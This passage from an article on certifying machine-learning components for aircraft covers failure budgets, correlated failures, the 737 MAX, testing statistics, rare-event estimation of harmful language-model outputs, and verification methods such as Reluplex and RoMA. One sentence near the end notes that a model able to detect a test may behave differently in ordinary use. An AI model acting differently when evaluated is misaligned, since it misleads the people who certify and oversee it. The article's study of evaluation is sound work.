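2. They divide that limit among the parts that could cause the failure. The learned component's share is 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. They halve this to allow for an average flight of four hours with two signs, which leaves 2 in 10,000.
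3. They work out how many images the system has to decide on. At 30 knots, an aircraft travels about 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and another 20 while braking. The system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, so it has a little over a second, and in that time it processes 12 images.
4. They choose a rule for combining the images. The system confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of the 12, so it takes 7 misses to lose a sign.
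5. They find the miss rate per image, $p$, at which 7 or more misses are rare enough.

For the last step, Pai treats each image as an independent trial, like the toss of a biased coin:

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, and at that rate the formula gives about 5 missed signs in 100,000. The earlier assessment used a cruder formula, with a rule of 5 detections in 12 and a miss rate of up to 19%. For that rule and miss rate, Pai's formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

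The derivation has the same structure as the one for the aircraft detector, but it starts from a limit a million times looser because the harm is minor. The system also has no internal backup. Pai calls this the weakest arrangement, since the failure of any one element disables the whole chain. The pilots are the other safeguard, and the engineers accounted for them when they rated the harm.

A network may miss one image in ten and still lose only one sign in 20,000, but this result depends almost entirely on the assumption that misses are independent from one image to the next. Twelve images taken in about a second show the same sign in the same light, so a network that cannot read the sign in the first image will probably fail in the next eleven. If the images were perfectly alike, a 10% miss rate per image would mean a 10% miss rate per sign, which is 500 times the limit. A much weaker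 dependence also exceeds the limit. If snow covers one sign in 1,000 so that the network misses every image of it, the system is already at five times the limit, although the miss rate per image has risen only from 10% to 10.1%.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent and uses the formula only to set the requirement. Engineers must then verify the component on realistic sequences, against both the limit per image and the limit per taxi operation. That is a fair defence, but it means that developers can use the 10% figure only to decide whether a network is good enough to be worth testing further, and that only the limit per taxi operation protects the aircraft.

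Under the 6-in-12 rule, the aircraft detector could miss the aircraft in nearly a quarter of images and still miss only 1 encounter in 100, if misses were independent from one image to the next. But an aircraft on a steady collision course stays at almost the same point in the pilot's view and grows slowly at first. Successive images of it are therefore very similar, and a detector that misses it in one is likely to miss it in the next. The certifier should set the requirement per encounter and let the developer choose whatever rate per image achieves it.

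Pai also leaves false detections for later work and says this makes the requirements too optimistic. A developer can always reduce misses by confirming an aircraft on weaker evidence, such as detections in 3 of 12 images. The aircraft detector's separate 2% limit on false warnings restricts how weak that evidence can be.

### What a failure probability means for fixed software

Giving the network a failure probability departs from normal aviation practice. Engineers assign probabilities to hardware, which wears out at random. They assign software a development assurance level instead, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic down to E for software with no effect on safety. A higher level requires more work to find and correct mistakes, but no level corresponds to an hourly failure rate.

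A trained network that has stopped learning is just as fixed as ordinary software. The same image always produces the same answer. What varies is the images, and Pai therefore defines the network's failure probability as the total probability of meeting an input that it gets wrong:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[\text{wrong on } x]\; P(x)$$

The first term inside the sum is 1 for inputs the network gets wrong and 0 for the rest, and the second is how often each input occurs in service. The failure probability therefore depends on both the detector and its operating domain. A detector that misses white aircraft against snow could have a very low failure probability in Florida and an unacceptable one in Finland. If the applicant's test images contain less snow than the routes the airplane will fly, the measured rate is wrong for those routes, however many images the applicant used.

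### Why two trained models fail together

Installing two detectors from different companies, each of which misses 1 encounter in 100, may not be enough to meet the limit. The detectors would share no code, but they would observe the same sky, so they may miss the same encounters.

Suppose that 2% of encounters happen in difficult conditions, such as haze with the sun behind the other aircraft. Each detector misses 40% of the aircraft in those conditions and 0.2% in the rest, for an overall miss rate of about 1%. Suppose also that, within each kind of condition, the detectors' misses are independent. Both would miss the same aircraft in about 32 encounters per 10,000, since 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.0032. Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts only 1 in 10,000. The detectors exceed the permitted failure rate by a factor of 32 because the same conditions are difficult for both.

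John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same pattern in ordinary software in the 1980s. They had students at two universities independently write 27 programs from one specification, then ran them all on a million test cases. The programs were individually reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

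Trained models have further reasons to fail together. Developers often use the same public image collections or start from the same pretrained network, so both detectors may lack examples of the same kind of aircraft. People who label images overlook the same faint specks. If both detectors use one camera, a dirty lens makes both fail. Using separate teams and data makes these shared failures less likely, and using a different kind of sensor reduces them more. These measures don't justify claiming full independence, so the applicant has to estimate the remaining dependence. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, likewise suggests that engineers analyse AI as a dependent failure mode and drop the usual assumption of independence.

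### What a simple backup buys

A backup that contains no trained model can avoid many of the shared causes of failure. For the aircraft detector, the backup could be a radio receiver that picks up signals from other aircraft's transponders, the devices that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. A short program would warn the pilot if another aircraft came too close too quickly. Neither glare nor an unfamiliar paint scheme affects the receiver. Engineers can also fully specify the program and check it by conventional methods, which they cannot do for the detector.

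The receiver cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. If more than 1 dangerous encounter in 100 involves such an aircraft, the backup exceeds its permitted failure rate even if nothing breaks. Gliders are a particular worry because many carry no transponder and their thin white wings are hard to detect with a camera. Both safeguards could therefore miss the same glider, even though they have no parts in common. The applicant might add a radar or ask for a certificate limited to airspace where every aircraft must carry a transponder.

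Valiaveedu describes a more general version of this design, in which a conventional system he calls a "guardian angel" runs beside the AI and takes over when risk rises. The AI can then be designed for efficiency while the guardian handles safety, and the certifier can examine the AI in less detail. This works well where a safe fallback exists, as when a reactor's protection system shuts it down. It is harder to ensure that the guardian takes over when it should. If it does so only when the AI's own confidence falls, a detector that is confident but wrong that the sky is empty will never trigger it. The calculation can therefore include the guardian only if it has its own way of recognising danger.

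Some monitors check only whether incoming images resemble those the developers planned for, since the detector's measured performance applies only to such images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, includes these checks during flight. It studies a camera system for detecting other aircraft that closely resembles the running example. A monitor of this kind could warn the pilot that smoke has made the detector unreliable. It would not find the other aircraft, so the applicant should not count it as a second detector. It also cannot catch an error on an image that looks normal.

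### Caps on what anyone may claim for software

Nuclear regulators limit the reliability that an applicant may claim for a single system, however good the evidence appears. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation treats one failure in 100,000 demands (occasions on which the system has to act) as about the best claim anyone could support for a simple system, and expects weaker claims for complex or novel ones. The international nuclear standard IEC 61226 suggests a limit of about one in 10,000 for a single system that relies on software, even if its developers followed the strictest rules.

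The caps exist because copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Four identical computers watching a reactor's temperature protect it well against a broken circuit, but if the program mishandles some rare combination of readings, all four will mishandle it together, as would a fifth. Careful development makes such mistakes less likely, but nobody has a sound way to convert that care into a figure like one in ten million. An applicant who needs a lower failure rate than the cap allows has to add a second system that works differently. At Sizewell B in England, the computerised system that shuts down the reactor has a backup that does not use computers.

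Regulators have good reason to prefer a cap that is too low to a reliability claim that is too high. A cap is a judgement, and it may give an excellent program less credit than it deserves. The added system also costs money and can cause needless shutdowns. But an excessive claim could leave a reactor without protection when it needs it, and the people who assess the claim often have no failures to learn from.

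The running example shows how a cap would work in aviation. Without a backup, the detector must fail no more than once in 10,000 encounters, which is the strongest reliability claim IEC 61226 suggests for conventional software. A certifier could reasonably limit a trained network to a weaker claim, say 1 in 1,000. That cap would exclude the detector on its own. It would also narrowly exclude the detector with the backup described earlier, because the detector would still have to reach 9.2 failures in 10,000, unless the applicant could show that the two share 9% of their failures rather than 10%. Nobody can measure shared failures that precisely, so a sensible applicant would redesign the backup to leave a wider margin.

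### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, though it contained no AI, shows what happens when requirements are derived from wrong assumptions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the airplane's nose down in certain conditions. The airplane had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the airplane crashed into the Java Sea. MCAS also brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

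Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Under the FAA's scheme, a major failure may occur once in 100,000 hours, ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. A single fault may also cause it, so Boeing could rely on one sensor. During development, Boeing gave MCAS about four times as much control over the tail at low speeds but kept the rating. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, its own calculations and the ban on single points of failure would have forced it to change the design.

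The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots in the accidents faced a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings at the same time. Congressional investigators found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, lets MCAS act only once each time it detects a high angle, and ensures that pilots can overpower it.

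The aircraft detector needs a similar assumption, because a warning is in time only if the pilot still has time to turn away. If one pilot in 1,000 needs longer than the designers allowed, one correctly detected encounter in 1,000 would end in a collision, ten times the failure rate permitted for the detector and backup together. In Pai's taxiing example, a pilot who took four and a half seconds to react instead of three could not stop in time even if the system recognised the sign instantly at 85 metres. Designers therefore need evidence on reaction times from realistic trials with distracted crews, just as they need evidence on the miss rate from realistic images.

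### Why code coverage says little about a network

A derived limit specifies what the developer must achieve, but the certifier also wants to know how the developer worked to achieve it. For ordinary software, the records that link requirements to code and tests come with coverage measures, which show how much of the code the tests have run. If no test runs the code that handles a failed sensor, the coverage report shows the gap. Either the tests are incomplete or the program contains code that isn't based on any requirement.

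Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The program mostly multiplies and adds, performing the same operations on every image with different numbers. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. One picture of an airliner on a clear day would exercise the whole network without testing how it handles gliders in haze. Even an accurate coverage report could mislead a certifier who read it in the usual way.

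According to the three engineers, from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, European regulators instead want what EASA calls learning assurance. The developer must show, through planned and systematic work, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and can handle inputs that were not in its training data. The evidence comes from three stages.

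The first is data. The developer uses the operating domain to list what the images must contain, such as types of aircraft, distances, backgrounds and positions of the sun. It then collects and labels the images, checks the labels, and divides the images into separate sets for training, comparing candidate models and the final test. Splitting the aircraft detector's images at random would be a serious mistake, because neighbouring frames from one flight would land in both the training and test sets, and the detector would score well on images nearly identical to those it was trained on. All the images from a flight should go into the same set.

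For the next stage, training, Cima and colleagues expect the developer to decide in advance how it will measure performance and choose among models, and to train and compare models without using the test set. The final test estimates how well the chosen model works on new images and shows where it fails. If a developer tries fifty models on the test set and submits the best, some of that model's advantage is luck. The records should let a certifier trace the delivered model to its exact data and training settings, and see how often anyone used the test set.

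The last stage is implementation. Developers train networks on powerful computers, then convert them to run on the smaller computers an aircraft can carry, often with less precise numbers. The conversion can change a network's outputs, especially for a faint aircraft that it only just detected. EASA wants the developer to document every conversion and show that it has not made the network worse. Engineers must also check memory use and speed, since a correct detection that arrives two seconds late may be useless. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers can compare the installed model with the trained one only after putting the installed model into the wider system. Finally, an independent reviewer checks that the developer used the data correctly and that the data covered the operating domain.

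Good records of all this show whether the certifier can trust the test of the detector, but not that the detector misses fewer than 9.2 encounters in 10,000. The FAA has worried that a process-based standard will draw attention away from the finished component. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency wants applicants to set requirements for the component itself, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data, and then to prove that the deployed version meets them. The certifier needs both kinds of evidence because a developer can follow the process faultlessly and still produce a poor detector, and a good test score means little if the developer leaked the test images into training.

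The FAA has so far worked from individual cases. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on what evidence would support a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network and its operating domain, the training data and procedure, and the test results. This was a low-risk example to learn from because the pilot is free to ignore the advice and the network's development level was only D, though the network still had to meet that level's full requirements.

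### Where the rules stand

EASA's most recent completed guidance is Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work together with them (Level 2). A detector that only warns the pilot would probably be Level 1. EASA describes the guidance as a first set of usable objectives and not yet definitive, though it can apply the objectives in individual certification projects.

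Proposed Issue 3, published on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, which may operate with little or no human intervention. It also covers reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August, and its consultation page still labels the document a proposal. A detector that steered the airplane away without human supervision would need the new Level 3 guidance.

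EASA is developing the binding rules separately. Its first proposed AI rules (NPA 2025-07) set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They would require the training and test data to represent the operating domain and be independent of each other. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA also intends to forbid systems from learning while in service and, at first, to limit how critical an AI system's role may be. A developer could still retrain a detector on the ground and submit the new version as a controlled change. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial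 Intelligence Consultation* (2025), but AVweb described it as forthcoming on 10 September.

Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, which the American body SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European partner EUROCAE calls ED-324. If the FAA and EASA both accept it, a manufacturer could prepare one set of evidence for both. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft, with target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for worked examples showing applicants how to use it.

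The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service, and only up to development level C, the level for failures with major effects. EASA has taken the same position and will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B. This is a problem for the aircraft detector, because its failure could contribute to a catastrophe. Conventional practice sometimes lets engineers develop one of two independent safeguards to level C if they develop the other to level A. The applicant might therefore develop the detector to level C and the radio backup to level A, if it could show that the two are independent. But EASA allows no reduction merely because a learned component is part of a larger system, so the applicant would need to agree with EASA on whether this route is open before building anything.

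## Working out how much testing can show

Before paying for any test flights, an applicant can work out what ordinary testing could show. Testing could show that the aircraft detector misses no more than 9.2 encounters in 10,000, the limit that allows for an imperfect backup, but not that the whole airplane has no more than one collision per billion flight hours.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the detector misses a share $p$ of encounters. If encounters are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. After a clean record, the certifier asks how high $p$ could be before such a record became implausible. At 95% confidence, "implausible" means a probability below 5%, so the upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

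$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean trials give an upper bound of 3%, a thousand give 0.3%, and no number of trials brings it to zero. The applicant needs about 3,270 clean encounters to bring the bound down to the detector's limit. A single miss raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.74, so the applicant would then need about 5,200 encounters.

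| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a detector twice as good as required passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,270 | 22% |
| 1 | 5,200 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,900 | 39% |
| 5 | 11,500 | 57% |

A test that allows no misses is the shortest, but it rejects many good detectors. A detector needs a miss rate about 28 times lower than the limit to have a 90% chance of passing. The applicant can improve its odds by choosing a longer test that allows a miss, but it must choose the length in advance. If it can switch to the one-miss test after a miss in the shorter one, a detector exactly at the limit passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

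If a dangerous encounter happens once per 100,000 flight hours, 3,270 of them would take 327 million hours to occur naturally. The applicant therefore has to stage them, by flying two aircraft towards each other at slightly different heights, or simulate them.

Staged encounters count as evidence only if they resemble the ones the detector will meet in service. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) recommends that the test set cover the whole operating domain and include rare cases, weighted by how often they occur in operation.

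### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

To show that a system fails no more than once per billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. One unit running day and night would take about 342,000 years. Ten thousand units would take 34 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

In 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined possible ways around this arithmetic. One was to fix each failure as it appeared and extrapolate from the growing time between failures. But at such low failure rates, collecting enough failures to extrapolate from takes far too long. Another was to run several separately written programs together and multiply their failure probabilities. This is valid only if the programs fail independently, and the only direct way to check that is to observe how often they fail together. That takes as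 long as testing the combined system, so an applicant who uses this method to avoid the testing has to assume independence.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a Bayesian route. Suppose an assessor begins with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for $t$ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another $s$ hours without failing is

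$$P(\text{no failure in the next } s \text{ hours}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure, and about one chance in a million of running for a billion more. The program may in fact be good enough to run for a billion hours, but the assessor cannot tell that from the test.

Cars face the same problem, although the limit they must meet is much less demanding. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. Human drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving at 25 miles per hour around the clock would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within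 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires observing nearly a hundred deaths. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, less than half of the 275 million.

### Counting earlier evidence

Certifiers usually start with some opinion. They may know that the developer's last five products worked well, or have inspected its methods and found them careful. Bayesian inference can combine such evidence with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly supply those.

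Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London, developed, asks for much less. The certifier might state only that they are 90% sure the detector misses no more than 1 encounter in 10,000. The calculation then makes the least favourable assumption about everything the certifier left unsaid. It places the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above the limit, where a bad detector is hardest to tell from a good one. If $\theta$ is the starting confidence, $\varepsilon$ the rate the certifier believes in and $L$ the limit, then after $n$ clean trials

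$$P(\text{detector meets } L) = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-L)^n}$$

With a starting confidence of 90%, about 910 clean encounters are enough to reach 95%, instead of 3,270. With a starting confidence of 50%, the applicant needs about 3,600, slightly more than the rule of three asks for. (The two methods answer different questions. The rule of three finds which failure rates would make the record surprising, while the Bayesian formula gives the probability that the detector is good.)

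Most of the reduction in testing comes from the certifier's initial confidence, and the method can go wrong if that confidence is unjustified. If the certifier starts at 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, the final confidence after those 910 encounters should be 68%. A certifier who started at 95% would need no tests. For a learned detector, there may be few earlier products to judge by, and good development records do not convert into a percentage.

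Even with this method, testing is not a practical way to show that an airplane meets the limit of one in a billion. A certifier who was already 90% sure that the airplane was ten times better than required would still need about 830 million hours without a collision, or 95,000 years of continuous flight by one airplane.

### Oversampling the dangerous cases

If the applicant suspects that gliders in haze cause many of the misses, it can use importance sampling, which means simulating them far more often than they occur and then scaling the result back down. Suppose gliders in haze make up 1 in 1,000 dangerous encounters. An ordinary sample of 2,000 encounters would contain about two of them, so the applicant instead simulates 2,000 encounters of which half involve gliders in haze. The detector misses 300 of those gliders. Because they are 500 times more common in the simulation than in reality,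 each miss counts as 1/500 of a miss. The 300 misses therefore count as 0.6 of a miss in 2,000 encounters, which adds 3 in 10,000 to the estimated miss rate.

The estimate depends on the share being 1 in 1,000. Near a gliding club the true share might be 5 in 1,000, and these gliders alone would add 15 in 10,000, well over the limit. The simulated haze must also make the detector fail as often as real haze does, which is why Durand and colleagues want applicants to validate any simulator with flight tests. The applicant also cannot oversample a danger that nobody has thought of.

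Researchers now use importance sampling to estimate how often language models give harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed why a few samples are not enough. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

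To avoid drawing so many, they altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers more often. They sampled $k$ answers from the unsafe version and corrected for its bias:

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of answer $x_i$ under the original and unsafe versions, and $h$ is 1 if a judging model rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But Angell and colleagues could check them only against 10,000 ordinary samples, too few to accurately estimate a probability far below 1 in 10,000.

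Their estimates also changed enormously with the wording of the request. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer to one request at 5 in a trillion. When another model paraphrased the request, without attempting a jailbreak, the estimate rose to 1.5 in 1,000. A certifier could therefore conclude very little about the model from the first figure, which applies to only one wording.

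Importance sampling can also fail without any obvious sign. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the estimate becomes unstable or collapses if the substitute model rarely produces a kind of failure that matters in the original model. The few samples of that kind carry very large weights, and a test that happens to contain none gives too low an estimate.

Changing the definition of failure can cause the same problem. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used two importance-sampling methods to estimate how often a small story-writing model produced toxic text. They then lowered the threshold for "toxic" and reused the old samples. This gave estimates of 1.1 and 1.2 in 10,000, but the true rate was about 2.9 in 10,000. So if a certifier widens the definition of a catastrophic failure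 after an incident, the applicant should generate new samples.

Liu and colleagues avoid the substitute model by having the original model write many answers at once. They pause it at intervals to copy the unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure and discard some of the rest. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the total stays correct. After the change of definition, most versions of this method still gave estimates within about 3% of the true rate. Single runs are much less dependable. In another test, 40 runs of one version averaged 1.3 in 100,000, close to the true rate, but the typical spread between runs was 2 in 100,000. A certifier should ask how many runs the applicant made and see the results of all of them.

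### Extrapolating from the worst scores

A test with no failures may still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use them to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more requests than anyone tested. For each test request they estimate the probability $P$ of a harmful answer and convert it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln P)$. If the worst scores follow a common pattern from extreme value theory, the worst score to expect in $n$ requests, $Q(n)$, lies on a straight line against the logarithm of $n$:

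$$\ln \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% of forecasts were too low.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for a forecast but too loose for a certificate, because an error that large can be the difference between passing comfortably and failing badly. Jones and colleagues also extrapolate by at most a factor of about a thousand, and they assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. People who want a dangerous answer violate that assumption by changing their requests when the first ones fail.

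For the aircraft detector, the applicant could record how many seconds the pilot had to spare at each warning and extrapolate to zero to estimate how often the detector would miss an aircraft. This would work if a miss were just a very late detection. But if the detector picks up most aircraft with ten seconds to spare and never detects a certain kind of glider, the applicant could not predict those misses from the recorded times.

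*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods on a simpler problem, which is to estimate the probability that a small language model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of one) is a particular token, given a random input. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and ran the model on over 4 billion inputs to find the true values. Importance sampling had lower average errors than extrapolation from the model's internal activations.

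A follow-up paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), makes that result less reassuring. It points out that before scoring each method's estimates, Wu and Hilton had adjusted them using the known true probabilities, which a certifier would not have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of exactly zero, which would look like a perfect result in a safety test.

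Parulekar and Liu instead divide the rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine successive one-in-ten probabilities, and estimating each of these takes only a modest number of samples. Their estimates had less bias than those of the best earlier extrapolation method but varied more from token to token. The earlier method tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor of catastrophic risk may prefer overestimates. They say that theirs is not a certification method. They tested it only on models of one to four layers. Even 4 billion inputs contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, so the "true" values they compared against are themselves uncertain by about half.

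### What the ACAS Xu proofs covered

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including those no test would reach. The best-known example for a neural network concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original design stored advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each network has 300 neurons, receives five numbers describing the distance between two aircraft, their angles and their speeds, and selects one of five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

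In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that checks such networks exactly. Each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once the program fixes which of these each neuron does, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve. Three hundred neurons allow $2^{300}$ combinations, but Reluplex can rule out most of them without checking each one. For 42 of the 45 networks, the team proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching. For some other requirements the program found inputs that violated them, and in a few cases it ran out of time.

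The proof does not show that the drone avoids the other aircraft. The distance and speed come from sensors, which may be wrong. A network can give reasonable advice at every moment and still reverse that advice so often that the drone never completes a turn. The requirement may also omit a dangerous case. A proof about exact numbers may not hold for a computer that rounds them. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard later used rounding errors to find inputs that fooled networks other tools had verified.

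Formal verifiers are also slow and limited to small networks of simple design, according to Durand and colleagues. Newer tools can handle larger networks, but a proof still needs a formula for the inputs it covers. ACAS Xu receives a distance and an angle, so engineers can write "nearby and straight ahead" as a formula. The aircraft detector receives camera images, and nobody can write a formula for all the images that contain a glider. A proof about an image network therefore usually establishes only that small changes to one particular picture do not change the network's answer.

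### How RoMA estimates a failure rate

If a network breaks a requirement for some inputs, the certifier needs to know how common those inputs are. An exact-counting program can divide the range of inputs into smaller and smaller pieces until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and then add up the unsafe ones. This quickly becomes too slow. RoMA, the method that Levy and Perl propose for official certificates, estimates the share from a sample. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe the steps for an image network:

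1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and make about 1,000 copies, changing each at random by no more than a set amount.
2. Run the network on every copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, apply a mathematical transformation that often makes them do so, and check again. If that fails too, stop without a result.
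4. Use the average and spread of the scores to calculate how often a wrong answer would exceed a chosen confidence level.

In one of their examples, the scores average 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, and a wrong answer counts as a failure if its confidence exceeds 0.6. That threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and about 4% of a normal distribution lies beyond it. The method therefore gives a failure rate of about 4% for random changes to this image. It does not cover changes that an attacker has chosen.

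The method can estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, but its estimates depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images gave normally distributed scores before the transformation. With it, Levy and Katz obtained a result for 82% of images in one experiment and 90% in another. The images without a result may well be the ones on which the network behaves most strangely, so a certifier should not let the applicant leave them out.

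Passing the check in step 3 is also weak evidence about the far end of the curve. Suppose 1 in 10,000 random changes makes the network confidently wrong, and the rest barely affect it. A sample of 1,000 would miss every bad case about 90% of the time. The scores in such a sample could fit a normal distribution very well and lead to an estimated failure probability of one in many millions. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method can certify an unsafe system if the sample misses a narrow region of failures.

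The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared RoMA's figures with exact counts. The two agreed to within one percentage point, but the comparison covered only six small artificial networks, which failed on between about 10% and 95% of inputs. An error of one point hardly matters at those rates, but it would be more than ten times the quantity the certifier wanted to measure at the detector's limit, which is less than a tenth of a point. Exact counting ran out of time on all five ACAS Xu networks that the 2025 study tried, although Levy and Perl write as if the comparison had included them.

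RoMA gives a result for one image at a time. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends it to a whole category by averaging the results for about 100 images. The airplane category scored 99.91%, using pictures of a single type of airliner. The paper allows for an error of five percentage points, so the true failure rate could be more than 50 times the measured 0.09%.

Even that margin depends on assuming that scores stay within five standard deviations of the average. They calculated the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for how far a sample's average may be from the true average. If an image can score anywhere from 0 to 1, a hundred images are too few for the formula to guarantee a five-point margin. The assumption makes the guarantee possible, but it excludes the rare, very bad image that a certifier is most worried about.

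Levy and Perl say that a developer can use the same inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a limit of one in a billion requires. For scores between 0 and 1 and 99% confidence, it requires about 2 billion billion samples.

### When the count is wrong

All these calculations depend on the number of independent trials, which an applicant can overstate without fabricating data. Suppose it collected its 3,270 clean encounters on 100 flights. Encounters on one flight share the same weather, camera and crew. If they all succeeded or failed together, the applicant would have only 100 independent trials and an upper bound of 3%, about 33 times the limit. With a mild correlation of 0.1 between encounters on the same flight, the test would be equivalent to roughly 780 independent trials, less than a quarter of the number claimed. The certifier should therefore ask for the number of flights,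 days and aircraft as well as the number of encounters.

The same problem can affect careful research. Angell and colleagues tested whether they could forecast the worst risk among unseen requests by using 30% of their data to predict the rest. They had 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests and split them at random, apparently without keeping paraphrases of the same request together. If so, almost every "unseen" request would have had paraphrases in the data used to make the forecast.

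Test encounters that resemble the training data should not count either. If 2,000 of the 3,270 came from flights that also supplied training images, only 1,270 are evidence about new situations, and the upper bound rises to about 2.4 in 1,000. Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate quality or certification team hold the test set so that developers never see it. Testers of language models also need to check whether the model can detect a test, because a model that can may behave differently in ordinary use.

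A retrained model is a new model, so its predecessor's clean record does not count towards its testing. If the developer of the aircraft detector released two updates a month, as Flok Health wants to do with its medical device, it would need about 78,000 clean encounters a year to test each version from scratch. Engineers can avoid some of this testing by running each new version on images recorded in old encounters, because the detector only watches and warns. This would not work for a system that steers, because different steering would have changed what the camera recorded.

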